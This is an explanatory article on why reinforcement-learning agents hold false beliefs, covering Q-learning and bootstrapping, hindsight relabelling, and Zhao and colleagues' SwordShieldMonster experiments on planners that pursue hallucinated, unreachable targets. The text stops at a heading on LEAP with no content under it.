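# Causes of false beliefs in reinforcement-learning agents

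## What a reinforcement-learning agent believes about its targets

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method for games, robots and, more recently, the later stages of training language models. As an agent learns, it estimates how much reward lies ahead, how far away a place is, or what will happen next. Some of these estimates are wrong, and some of the wrong ones stay wrong however long training continues. Why this happens depends on how the agent forms its estimates.

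### States, rewards and values

At each step, the agent chooses an action in the environment's current state, and the environment moves to a new state and produces a reward. The standard mathematical description, the Markov decision process, consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the rewards, and the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

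A small example is SwordShieldMonster, a grid game that Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) built for their experiments in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. The agent moves one cell at a time across a field strewn with lava, looking for the sword and shield it needs to defeat a monster. The state includes the agent's position and the items it carries. The episode (one run of the game) ends if the agent steps into lava or approaches the monster without both items. The agent receives a reward only at the end, for defeating the monster. Researchers call such rare rewards "sparse".

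A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action in each state. Comparing policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards, usually a discounted sum. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, and the one after that by γ², where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third action is worth 0.81 now. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the doctoral thesis of Zhao, who also led the SwordShieldMonster paper, points out that without discounting, an agent that earns 1 for reaching a goal gains nothing by reaching it sooner.

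The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The value of an action in a state is the sum it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. In a finite environment, at least one policy is best from every state at once, and many agents try to learn its action values, written Q. An agent that knew these values exactly would only have to pick the highest-valued action in each state.

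### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which dates from 1989, learns these values from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes one entry in its table of estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves. Textbooks call r + γ max Q(s′, a′) the "update target", but "backed-up value" avoids confusion with targets in the sense of places to reach.

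Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, with an exit beyond C. Leaving through the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.5. Midway through training, the agent is in B, where its estimate for moving right is 0.2. It moves to C, where its highest estimate for any move is 0.8. The backed-up value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.52 above the old estimate, so the estimate rises by half that gap, to 0.46. The true value of moving right from B is 0.9, and the estimate at B will approach it as the estimate at C rises towards its true value of 1.

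The agent raised its estimate for B without having seen the exit on that run, relying on its earlier estimate for C. This is called bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate towards another rather than towards an observed final result. The agent could instead wait until the episode ends and use the rewards it received. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn after every step, but the update is calculated the same way whether the estimate for C is right or wrong, so an error at C spreads to B and then to A.

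Sparse reward slows early learning. If every entry in the corridor table begins at zero, each update before the first exit gives 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0), which is zero. The first exit changes only the entry for C, to 0.5. On the next straight run through the corridor, B rises to 0.225, while A stays at zero until the run after that.

### Networks, stored experience and exploration

A table with one entry for each state and action works for a corridor but not for a video game, where the agent may never see the same screen twice. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, now usually a neural network, that takes a description of the state and outputs the estimates. The network generalises, so training on one state shifts its output for similar states, including states the agent has never visited. Zhao calls this a dilemma because the same effect can speed up learning or spoil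 an estimate that was already good. A network also returns a number for any input, including a description of a state that could never occur.

The Deep Q-Network of 2015, which learned Atari games from pixels, set the pattern for many later agents. It stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches from it. Q-learning can use these old transitions because its update does not require the current policy to have chosen the stored action. What the agent learns about therefore depends on the buffer's contents. Some agents also edit the buffer by hindsight relabelling, which records an attempt as if the state it reached had been its target.

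What enters the buffer depends in turn on the agent's actions. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out that another was better, so it also needs to explore, which means trying actions with lower estimates to learn about them. The Deep Q-Network acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. In practice, ε often starts at 1 and shrinks to a small value during training. A poor estimate can lead the agent away from the experience that would improve it, whereas most supervised learning starts from a fixed set of examples.

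Q-learning with a table converges to the true values if the agent explores enough and the step size shrinks suitably. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. Combining bootstrapping, function approximation and learning from another policy's data, which researchers call the deadly triad, can make estimates grow without limit. Zhao adds that carefully tuned networks often converge in practice, though no theorem guarantees it.

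### Where a belief can sit

Some agents plan using targets. A target is a state, or set of states, for the agent to reach, such as "stand next to the monster holding both items". The agent can propose a target itself or be given one by someone else. The agent's generator proposes targets, and some agents also have an evaluator that judges whether a proposed target can be reached and is worth reaching. A target is feasible if the agent has a nonzero probability of reaching it from its current state. A proposed target that is not feasible is called a hallucinated target.

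Here, an agent has a false belief when it explicitly holds an estimate that differs from what is true of the environment, or behaves as though it did. The word "belief" does not imply understanding or experience. The evidence for a false belief depends on where the estimate is located.

The simplest case is a value estimate, because anyone who knows both the agent's estimate and the true value can calculate the error by subtraction. The true value depends on the policy, however. Moving right from B is worth 0.9 to an agent that heads straight for the exit and less to one that still wanders at random, so an estimate can be accurate for the agent's current policy and wrong for the best one. A wrong value also does not always lead to a wrong action. If the estimates for every action in a state are too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions is unchanged. A value error alone therefore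 shows only that the agent misjudges how much reward lies ahead.

Estimates of distance and feasibility are more specific. Zhao and colleagues define the distance to a target as the number of steps until the agent first enters it, and feasibility within τ steps as the probability that this distance is at most τ. Both depend on the target, the starting state and the policy. A cell may be six steps away under one policy but unreachable under another that always turns back at the lava. For a given starting state and policy, an evaluator that assigns a substantial probability to reaching a target is wrong about what can happen if the true probability is zero, regardless of the reward.

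An agent's beliefs are harder to infer from a learned model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward or proposes a more distant state. Suppose the model produces a picture of the SwordShieldMonster grid with no agent on it. This shows that the model generates impossible states, but not that the agent expects to reach them, since an evaluator may reject the picture. Many planners, however, have no such evaluator. Zhao and colleagues note that these methods assume a target is reachable if the generator can produce it. In such an agent, the false belief is part of the design and can't be found by looking for a wrong feasibility estimate, because the agent makes none.

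Behaviour alone is the weakest evidence of what an agent believes. An agent that keeps walking up to a sealed door may have a high value estimate for the far side, but it may also be exploring, or pursuing some other goal with accurate estimates, as in cases of goal misgeneralization. Its behaviour shows only that it acts as if the door would open. A stronger claim requires inspecting the agent's estimates or running a second experiment in which the rival explanations predict different actions.

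### Unfinished learning and delusion

Most wrong estimates are merely unfinished. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out how much experience Q-learning with a table needs when it updates only the state and action it has just visited. Let μ be the long-run share of visits that goes to the rarest pair of state and action, and ε now the largest error one will tolerate in any entry. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of steps that suffices is

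1 / ( μ (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )

plus a start-up cost that hardly depends on ε. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the experience required. If the rarest pair comes up a hundredth as often, the requirement grows a hundredfold. And if the agent never visits some pair, μ is zero and the guarantee is gone: the update leaves every unvisited entry exactly as it was, so that entry keeps its starting value for good.

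The maximum in the update is another source of error that more data reduces. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high by chance. For the simpler version that updates every entry at once, Chen and colleagues' bound on overestimation is about ten times their bound on underestimation when γ is 0.99. Both bounds shrink towards zero as samples accumulate.

Both kinds of error can occur in the corridor. Add a dead end, D, which the agent enters by moving down from B. The only action in D leaves the agent there with no reward. The true value of D is 0, but suppose its estimate starts at 0.8. Each time the agent acts in D, the update multiplies the estimate by 0.95. The first update gives 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8) = 0.76. The estimate falls slowly because each update's target is 0.9 times the current estimate, but after 45 updates it is below 0.08.

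If the agent learns from a fixed record that contains the step from B into D but no action taken in D, the entry for D never changes. The estimate for moving down from B into D climbs towards 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, although the true value of that move is 0. Training ten times as long only brings the estimate closer to 0.72.

An error of this second sort is a delusion, a false belief that the agent's own training process gives it no way to correct. Zhao borrows the word from the study of human belief and uses it for false ideas that an agent cannot reject. "Delusion" has several technical senses in this literature. "Delusional bias", for example, is a particular fault in Q-learning with function approximation.

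A false belief is corrected only if the training data contain something that contradicts it and the update rule changes the belief in response. In the corridor, the update rule was sound, but the data contained nothing that contradicted the belief. A planner that treats every generated target as reachable has the opposite problem. It may fail a thousand times to reach a target, but it keeps no estimate of feasibility that those failures could lower.

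Zhao and colleagues designed their evaluator to meet both requirements. Its rule defines the distance from a state to the target as one plus the distance from the next state, and treats the distance as infinite if the episode ends without success. The estimate for an unreachable target therefore rises each time that target comes up in training. The rule does not raise estimates for targets that never come up, so the choice of training data needed separate work. The researchers argue that simply scaling up badly chosen training does not help.

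With a network, the first requirement is less strict than it sounds. Evidence about one state can correct the estimate for a similar state, so a state's absence from the data does not prove that its estimate can't be corrected. This generalization can also create a false belief about a state the agent has never seen. Whether an error counts as a delusion therefore depends on the whole training process, and the same wrong estimate may stop being one if different data goes into the buffer. In a single run of limited length, a delusion can look like an error that is being corrected very slowly, and telling them apart requires inspecting or varying the training data.

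### Scoring a belief against the truth

A researcher needs the true value to call an estimate false, and for most environments of practical interest that value is unknown. In small environments with known rules, however, researchers can compute it with dynamic programming, a family of methods that work from those rules.

The method uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Writing this equation for every state gives one linear equation per unknown value. For the corridor, under the policy that always moves right, the equations are v(C) = 1, v(B) = 0.9 × v(C) and v(A) = 0.9 × v(B), so the values of C, B and A are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. For the dead end, the equation is v(D) = 0.9 × v(D), so v(D) = 0.

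Value iteration can find the best policy's values. It applies the same kind of update as Q-learning, but it updates every state and action in each sweep and uses the true probabilities instead of samples. Chen and colleagues give the proof that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 sweeps. The calculation needs no exploration or stored experience, so gaps in the agent's data cannot distort it.

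The same method also gives distances. Zhao gives every step a reward of −1, removes the discount and treats the target as an end point. The expected total reward, with its sign reversed, is then the expected number of steps to the target. Comparing this number with the evaluator's output shows how much the agent misjudges the distance to each target.

Solving the equations directly is practical only for small environments, because the work grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states mean about a thousand times the work. Zhao and colleagues give the lack of ground truth as a main reason why delusional behaviour in planning agents has been studied so little, and they built SwordShieldMonster to get around this problem. An experiment in such a grid can show that a certain way of training produces a certain false belief, but not how often this happens in a large system,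 where no one can compute the right answer.

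## A planner that learns only from states it has reached

A planning agent can propose a place that it will never reach, estimate that the place is a few steps away, and set off for it repeatedly. In *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) traced this behaviour to how such agents assemble their training data. The agent trains only on states it has reached, but when it plans it must also judge states that its generator has made up. The paper is an early version of the research behind SwordShieldMonster, and the researchers kept this explanation when they revised the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

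### The game

SwordShieldMonster suits this question because the agent cannot undo some of its moves. In the main experiments, the agent sees the whole 12-by-12 grid from above. The researchers choose the density of the randomly placed lava, but every board has a safe path to the sword, the shield and the monster. The agent picks up an item by stepping onto its cell and can never put it down. It is rewarded only for defeating the monster at the end.

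The states fall into four classes, according to which of the two items the agent holds. In the notation of Zhao's thesis, ⟨1,0⟩ means that the agent holds the sword but not the shield, and ⟨0,1⟩ means the reverse. An agent that fetches the sword first goes from ⟨0,0⟩ to ⟨1,0⟩ and then to ⟨1,1⟩. An agent that fetches the shield first goes through ⟨0,1⟩ instead. These are the only possible changes of class, so no single episode visits both ⟨1,0⟩ and ⟨0,1⟩.

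Unreachable states are common even on a board without lava. Of the 16 pairings of the agent's current class with a target class, 7 are impossible. An agent that holds both items, for example, can no longer reach the other three classes. The researchers also use a simpler game, RandDistShift, in which the agent needs no items and only has to cross the lava to a goal. There, it can reach any state from any other until the episode ends.

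### How the planner picks a target

The generator is a neural network trained on the agent's past observations. It proposes a target, which is a picture of the board with the agent somewhere on it, possibly many moves from its current position. The evaluator estimates how the current state and the target are related, for instance how many steps apart they are. Zhao named the two parts after systems that psychiatrists distinguish in the human brain, one that forms beliefs and one that checks them.

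A target is worth pursuing if it leads to reward. Zhao and colleagues express this as

U(s, g) = r(s, g) + γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here s is the current state, g is the target and k is the number of steps the agent spends pursuing it. The agent stops when it reaches the target or when a time limit, τ, runs out, so k is the smaller of the distance to the target and τ. r(s, g) is the discounted reward collected on the way. The agent ends in state sₖ, and V(sₖ) is the value of continuing from there. SwordShieldMonster gives no reward before the end, so r(s, g) is zero for any target short of the monster. The value of such a target is then V(sₖ) multiplied by γ once for each step taken.

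The formula uses the state in which the agent actually ends up. A planner cannot know that state in advance, so it uses the target instead. This is harmless if the agent will reach the target. If the target is infeasible, the agent will end up somewhere else, and the planner will have evaluated the journey using the value of a state the agent does not reach. Some hallucinated targets are not states of the game at all, so V has no correct value for them, but the agent's value network still outputs a number.

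Skipper, one of the planners in the research, extends this calculation to chains of targets. It builds a graph that connects the current state and a set of candidate targets from the generator, and labels the links with the evaluator's estimates. Skipper then runs value iteration on this small graph and heads for a target on the best path. If the evaluator estimates that one link is much shorter than it really is, the whole plan can change.

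### Kinds of target and kinds of error

Zhao and colleagues sort targets by whether the agent can reach them and match each kind of target to a kind of evaluation error.

| Target | Definition | Example from the game | Matching error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Some policy reaches it from the current state with probability above zero | An agent with no items considers a cell beside the sword, 12 moves away | E.0: the evaluator puts the cell out of reach |
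| Never feasible | No policy reaches it from any state | The generator proposes a cell ringed by lava | E.1: the evaluator puts the ringed cell two moves away |
| Infeasible from here | It is a real state, but no policy reaches it from the current state | An agent with both items considers a state in which it holds neither | E.2: the evaluator puts that state two moves away |

Some never-feasible targets are plain nonsense, such as a board with no agent on it. A target inside the ringed cell is harder to spot, because the picture breaks no rule of the game and only a check of the surrounding cells shows that the agent can't get in.

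Whether a target is feasible depends on the agent's current state. A picture of the agent beside the sword with empty hands may be a sensible target at the start of an episode, but after the agent has picked up the sword, the same picture is a hallucinated target. If an episode begins with the sword already in hand, the agent never had access to ⟨0,0⟩ or ⟨0,1⟩. Zhao suggests that researchers often overlook such targets because most studies of hallucination evaluate what a model generates without considering the agent's current state. Many environments, including RandDistShift, contain no such targets.

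A target may also be a set of states, such as "within one cell of the shield", and some of those states may be unreachable. Zhao and colleagues show that the unreachable states don't affect the probability of success, because the agent can only enter the set through a reachable one. A set is infeasible only if every state in it is infeasible, so an evaluator doesn't have to reject a target just because some of its states are unreachable.

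E.1 and E.2 cause harm only when the generator proposes a hallucinated target and the evaluator fails to reject it. If the evaluator does reject it, the agent wastes only a little computation. E.0 can cause harm without any hallucination, because an evaluator that wrongly rules out a safe route leaves the planner to choose among worse options, some of which may be hallucinated.

The researchers do not expect anyone to stop generators from hallucinating altogether, because the generalisation that lets a network propose a useful state on an unfamiliar board also lets it propose impossible ones. They therefore rely on the evaluator to catch the impossible states. But Zhao notes that Skipper and several other planners already estimated something like feasibility, and that their estimates for hallucinated targets were often wrong. A popular training method causes much of this error.

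### Hindsight relabelling

Early in training, an agent in SwordShieldMonster almost never brings both items to the monster, so its reward is nearly always zero. It also rarely reaches the targets it sets for itself. At this stage the targets may be poor, too hard or too similar, and an agent that trains only on the targets it is currently pursuing can learn badly. In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed Hindsight Experience Replay, which addresses this problem by using failed attempts for training.

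Suppose the agent starts with empty hands, aims for the sword, and wanders for ten moves without finding it. Relabelling works as follows.

1. The agent stores each move in its replay buffer as a transition.
2. It takes one stored transition, say the move from the fourth state to the fifth, and picks another state from the record, say the eighth.
3. It attaches the eighth state to the transition as its target, as if the agent had been trying to get there all along.
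4. It checks whether the move reached this new target. The move into the fifth state did not, whereas the move from the seventh state to the eighth would have.
5. It trains on the result, which now concerns a journey from the fourth state to the eighth.

Ten moves pass through 11 states, counting the start. These give 55 pairs of a state and a later state, and in every pair the agent got from the first to the second. An episode that taught the agent nothing about the sword therefore still supplies 55 examples of reaching a state, none of which needs any reward from the game. This is why the method became so common where reward is sparse. According to Zhao and colleagues, most of the follow-up research concentrated on how much faster agents learned about targets they could reach.

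But relabelling also discards evidence about the original target. Suppose that target had been the ringed cell instead of the sword. Ten moves that failed to reach the cell would be weak evidence that it is hard to reach. Relabelling replaces the cell with a state that the agent visited, so the relabelled transition no longer includes the cell. Zhao and colleagues base their analysis on an agent whose generator and evaluator learn only from relabelled transitions. Such an agent would learn nothing about the ringed cell, though it would learn something about every place it passed.

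### What FUTURE and EPISODE leave out

What the evaluator learns depends on which states the method picks as replacement targets. The two usual rules are FUTURE, which picks a state the agent visited later in the same episode, and EPISODE, which picks any state from the same episode.

Under FUTURE, the agent went on to reach every replacement target, so the training data contain no infeasible targets. An evaluator that labeled every target reachable would be right about every pair it trained on. This becomes a problem when the generator proposes a state from the agent's past, such as the board before the agent took the shield, because nothing in the training data distinguishes that state from one the agent can still reach.

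EPISODE does better because it also pairs states with earlier ones. If the agent picks up the sword halfway through an episode, some transitions from the second half will have an infeasible target from the first half. But the agent collects the items in only one order per episode, so no episode contains both a state where it holds only the sword (⟨1,0⟩) and a state where it holds only the shield (⟨0,1⟩). EPISODE can therefore never pair these two classes, however many episodes the agent plays, and can produce only five of the seven impossible combinations of classes.

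Even the other five appear only if an episode crosses from one class to another. To speed up training, Zhao and colleagues let episodes begin in any state that does not end the game, so many begin with one or both items already in hand. An episode that begins in ⟨1,1⟩ stays in that class, so EPISODE cannot draw a target from the other three. The researchers acknowledge that this choice of starting states raises the risk of E.2 errors and conclude that an evaluator trained on EPISODE alone cannot deal with them.

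Both rules select targets from states that the agent has visited, so they leave out targets that are never feasible. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a discrepancy between training and reasoning, because the agent trains on targets it has experienced but then has to reason about hallucinated ones.

The same rules also leave out feasible targets that are far away. In the ten-move episode, ten of the 55 pairs are one move apart and only one spans all ten moves. Playing more ten-move episodes never produces a longer pair. In SwordShieldMonster an episode lasts at most 128 moves, and dense lava ends many episodes much sooner, especially while the agent still moves more or less at random. An evaluator trained mainly on neighbouring states may misjudge a real route across the board, which is an E.0 error. FUTURE and EPISODE share this weakness because both take targets only from within one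 episode.

The generator should propose states ahead of the agent, so FUTURE suits it better than EPISODE, which trains it on states that the agent has left behind and may not be able to revisit. The evaluator has to be trained on bad targets to learn that they are bad, so training both parts on the same relabelled data makes one of them worse.

### The distance update

The choice of data matters so much because of the way the evaluator learns. In symbols, its rule for distance is

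D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where D(s, g) is the estimated number of steps from state s to target g under the agent's policy, and s′ is the next state. Two end conditions complete it:

- D(s′, g) = 0 if s′ belongs to the target.
- D(s′, g) = ∞ if s′ ends the episode and does not belong to the target.

The agent estimates the number of steps between two states by adding one step to its own estimate for the next state. This is bootstrapping again, with steps in place of rewards. If the agent instead stored the number of moves it took, a roundabout route would make a nearby state look far away.

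The evaluator's network outputs a histogram, which gives a probability for each possible distance. The largest distance in the experiments is 16, so the evaluator cannot output infinity for an unreachable target. The researchers clip the distance to 16 instead.

Under FUTURE, the infinite condition never applies. When a move ends the episode, the only later state is the one the move has just reached, so any target the transition is given has already been reached. EPISODE can trigger the condition by giving a fatal step into lava an earlier state as its target. The rule is sound in both cases, but the data from FUTURE never trigger its most informative part.

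The rule also explains why training on short episodes does not teach the evaluator the distances that a long episode would. Suppose one episode runs from X to Y and another from Y to Z. To learn the distance from X to Z, the evaluator must update its estimates along the whole route with Z as the target. The episode that contains X does not contain Z, so neither FUTURE nor EPISODE ever pairs X with Z. A network may still estimate the distance by generalising from similar journeys, but it receives no direct training on this one.

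### Two states that lead to each other

A two-state example shows what happens when the target is unreachable. Suppose the agent holds both items and is trying to reach g, a state in which it holds neither. Its policy takes it from cell A to the neighbouring cell B and back, and neither move ends the episode. The evaluator begins with an estimate of 2 for both states, perhaps because g looks like a nearby state that the agent can reach.

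If training includes g as a target for both states, each sweep updates both estimates from their previous values:

| Sweep | D(A, g) | D(B, g) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 14 | 16 | 16 |

After 14 sweeps both estimates have reached the cap. No single move showed that g was unreachable. Each estimate rose because the other had risen, and the planner never reached g, so it never got the zero that would have kept them from rising.

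If training never includes g as a target for A or B, both estimates stay at 2 no matter how many sweeps follow. Both are then delusions, like the entry for the dead end in the corridor.

For a reachable target, the same starting estimate could have been correct. If the move from B led to g instead of back to A, the rule would give D(B, g) = 1 and D(A, g) = 2, and further training would not change either value. You can't tell from the number whether the evaluator learned it or started with it. If B led into lava, the infinite condition would set the estimate for B to 16 in a single update, and the estimate for A would follow in the next sweep. Targets that are infeasible from the current state take longer to detect than fatal ones, because the agent can keep moving without any visible failure.

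The example treats D as a table, but in a network, training on other targets may raise or lower the estimate for g. Zhao and colleagues show examples in which the evaluator had never trained on the hallucinated target and estimated that it was close to almost every other state. This is plausible when most training pairs are short, successful journeys, but the estimate for any particular target depends on what the network treats as similar to it.

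### From a wrong distance to a wrong plan

An estimate of 2 can be enough to change what the agent does. Suppose an agent with both items has a real route to the monster of 20 steps, made up of two legs of ten with a feasible target in between. The generator also proposes a cell ringed by lava. The evaluator puts this cell 2 steps from the agent and 3 steps from the monster. Let the discount γ be 0.95 and count arrival at the monster as worth 1. The planner then compares

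- the plan through the ringed cell: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77
- the real route: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The planner chooses the ringed cell. If the agent then steps into the lava, the plan's true value is 0. If the agent instead spends 30 steps looking for a way in, ends up back where it started and then takes the real route, the value is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. But it may keep looking for longer, because its estimates will be unchanged the next time it plans, so it will choose the same cell again.

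The planner must also treat an estimate at the cap as "out of reach" and drop the target. Suppose training has raised the estimate for the first leg of the false plan from 2 to the cap of 16. A planner that took 16 literally would count 16 + 3 = 19 steps and value the plan at 0.38, slightly above the real route. Zhao and colleagues added a step to Skipper that removes candidates the evaluator estimates to be unreachable from the current state. The cap is also why the real route is split into two legs, since a single leg of 20 steps would look as unreachable as the ringed cell.

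Training can correct the first leg of the false plan more than the second. The first leg starts from a real state, so a stored transition from that state can have the ringed cell as its target, and the distance estimate can rise. The second leg starts inside the ringed cell, where the agent has never acted. No stored transition begins there, so the distance update has no data for this leg. Zhao and colleagues note this limit for never-feasible targets in general. It does not apply to states that are only infeasible from the current state, because the agent has acted in them during other episodes.

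Correcting the first leg is enough to stop the agent from setting out, even if the second leg stays wrong. This correction requires training data that pairs real states with targets the agent did not reach from them. The researchers' corrective relabelling strategies supply such data.

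## Changing the training data of the same planner: the experiments

If gaps in the training data cause a planner's false beliefs, filling one gap should remove one kind of error and leave the others. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training evaluators on different mixtures of relabelled transitions while keeping the generator's training the same. They used two relabelling methods, GENERATE and PERTASK, to supply targets that FUTURE and EPISODE leave out.

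### Training on generated targets

GENERATE trains the evaluator on the targets that the generator proposes. The agent draws a stored transition from its replay buffer, passes the transition's state to the generator, and pairs the transition with the target that the generator proposes. Nobody has to label the impossible targets in advance, because the usual distance update raises the distance estimate if no move ever reaches the target, as with the cell ringed by lava. If the target is reachable, some moves reach it and keep the estimate low.

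The agent obtains the target when it trains on a transition, not when it stores it. This timing matters because the generator is still learning, so the impossible states it produces may change during training. This requires an extra run of the generator for every transition that GENERATE relabels.

Zhao and colleagues trace this idea to a 2014 paper by Talvitie, which identified the mismatch between training on real experience and planning with generated states. In 2021, Yang and colleagues used a similar mixture and got better estimates for feasible targets, but they did not examine its effect on estimates for hallucinated targets.

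### Training on states from other episodes

PERTASK picks the replacement target from all the states the agent has visited on the same board, in any episode. Each board has an identifier, so the agent can look up every stored state for that board. Suppose the agent fetched the shield first in one episode and the sword first in a later episode on the same board. Unlike EPISODE, PERTASK can pair a move the agent made in the later episode, while it held only the sword, with a replacement target from the earlier episode, a state where it held only the shield.

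PERTASK also pairs states that are further apart than any single episode covered. It should therefore reduce errors about both distant feasible targets (E.0) and targets that are infeasible from the current state (E.2). It can't pair any state with the ringed cell, because the agent has never been there, so it doesn't directly train against errors about never-feasible targets (E.1).

If the buffer held equal numbers of states from the four classes of SwordShieldMonster, about 44% of PERTASK's pairs would have an infeasible target, because seven of the 16 pairings of classes are impossible. FUTURE produces no such pairs. GENERATE produces them only when its generator proposes an infeasible target. On an unfamiliar board the generator may propose targets unlike those it proposed in training, so Zhao and colleagues expected PERTASK to be more effective than GENERATE where generalisation matters.

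### Why the new data are mixed with EPISODE

With a fixed number of training updates, every distant or impossible pair replaces a nearby one. In SwordShieldMonster, Zhao found that an evaluator trained on PERTASK alone judged nearby targets badly and that the agent did poorly on new boards. GENERATE also trains on pairs that may be far apart, so Zhao and colleagues warn that it may be inefficient at teaching the evaluator about feasible targets. Nearby feasible targets matter most to a planner because it has to make the next few moves before more distant targets become relevant.

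The distance update helps explain why PERTASK does damage when used alone. An estimate for a reachable target stops rising only because some moves arrive at the target and set the remaining distance to zero. In an episode of ten moves through 11 different states, EPISODE picks any of the 11 as the target, so about one relabelled move in 11 arrives at its target. If the buffer holds 300 different states for that board in equal numbers, only one move in 300 arrives under PERTASK. An even mixture of the two gives about one in 21, which keeps roughly half of EPISODE's arrivals and still includes the missing pairs.

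The researchers therefore combined the methods. Their default mixture starts with two-thirds EPISODE and one-third PERTASK. Each time the agent draws a transition for training, GENERATE has a one-in-four chance of replacing its target. EPISODE therefore supplies 2/3 × 3/4 = 50% of the targets, PERTASK 1/3 × 3/4 = 25%, and GENERATE the other 25%. The researchers compared this default with two simpler mixtures.

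| Mixture | EPISODE | PERTASK | GENERATE | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPISODE + GENERATE | 50% | 0% | 50% | Reduce E.1 errors |
| EPISODE + PERTASK | 50% | 50% | 0% | Reduce E.2 errors |
| All three | 50% | 25% | 25% | Reduce both |

EPISODE supplies half of the data in every row, so any difference between these mixtures must come from what fills the other half.

### Boards and measures

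In each run on SwordShieldMonster, the researchers sampled 50 training boards of 12 by 12 cells at difficulty 0.4, where higher difficulty means denser lava. Each episode took place on one of these boards, and the agent trained for 1.5 million moves in all. The researchers repeated the experiments with 20 random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals for the averages.

They then tested the agents on new boards, 20 at each of the difficulties 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The average difficulty is the same as in training, but individual boards may have more or less lava. Every test episode starts with the agent empty-handed at the edge furthest from the monster, whereas training episodes start in any state that does not end the game. The agent must therefore make the complete journey in the test, which many training episodes do not cover.

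The experiments use three measures.

- The first is the error in the estimated distance, compared with the ground truth from dynamic programming. If the evaluator puts the ringed cell 2 steps away, the true distance is infinite, clipped to 16, and the error is 14.
- The second is how often the planner chooses a hallucinated target.
- The third is how often the agent succeeds on the new boards.

The true distance to a feasible target changes during training because it depends on the agent's current policy. But an infeasible target is infinitely far away under every policy, so E.1 and E.2 errors are the easiest to compare between agents.

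### Which data removed which error in Skipper

Skipper, the planner that builds a graph of candidate targets, already had its own estimator, which outputs the discount that the agent will accumulate on the way to a target. Zhao and colleagues converted this discount into a distance. With γ = 0.95, a discount of 0.9025 corresponds to two steps, and a discount of zero means that the agent never arrives. The researchers compared the original planner with Skipper+, a version with their evaluator attached. They designed the evaluator to learn from the agent's moves and the generator's targets without requiring changes to the agent or the generator.

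With the three-part mixture, Skipper+ had much lower errors than the original for both kinds of infeasible target, chose hallucinated targets less often, and succeeded more often on new boards. However, Skipper+ also has an additional network, so these improvements cannot be attributed to the training data alone. Comparing the mixtures is more informative about the data's effect, because those agents share the same evaluator design and differ only in how they relabel.

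A larger share of GENERATE in the training data led to smaller errors about never-feasible targets, and a larger share of PERTASK led to smaller errors about targets infeasible from the current state. In each case, Skipper also pursued those targets less often. The three-part mixture gave results between those of the others for both kinds of target. Zhao and colleagues made it their default because they did not want to assume prior knowledge of which kind of infeasible target a new environment contains.

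On the new boards, EPISODE with PERTASK did best. This fits the structure of the game, where picking up an item cuts the agent off from every earlier class, so E.2 errors are the main danger. But PERTASK also improved the estimates for distant feasible targets, and an agent that judges long routes better may succeed more often even if it never meets a hallucinated target. The researchers interpret the results to mean that smaller errors lead to fewer delusional plans, which in turn lead to better performance. The measurements are consistent with this interpretation, but they can't show how much of the gain in success came from fewer delusional plans and how much came from better estimates for distant feasible targets.

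In some experiments, PERTASK also reduced E.1 errors, although it supplies no targets that are never feasible. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to generalisation in the evaluator's network, which may learn features of unreachable states from the examples it does have. GENERATE reduced E.1 errors but appeared to make Skipper's estimates for feasible targets somewhat worse.

### How rare hallucinations still spoil plans

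The generator in these experiments was fairly reliable. In SwordShieldMonster, roughly 92% of its proposals were feasible from the current state, about 5% were feasible only from other states, and about 3% were never feasible.

But a planner considers many candidates at once. If ten candidates each have an independent 8% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that at least one is hallucinated is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The planner looks for the route with the highest estimated value, so a hallucinated target whose distance the evaluator badly underestimates is more likely to be chosen than a sound target with an accurate estimate. Hallucinated targets can therefore make up a much larger share of the targets the planner pursues than of the candidates it considers.

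Training the generator on more varied data as well made the problem worse. Generators trained with the relabelling methods EPISODE or PERTASK proposed targets that were infeasible from the current state considerably more often than a generator trained with FUTURE. This makes sense, because a generator learns to imitate the targets in its data, including states that the agent can no longer reach. The evaluator needs those same states as examples of what to reject.

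The researchers therefore trained the generator on FUTURE in all later comparisons and varied only the evaluator's data. Even the FUTURE generator never stopped hallucinating, so an evaluator was still needed.

### LEAP, where one bad subgoal spoils the plan

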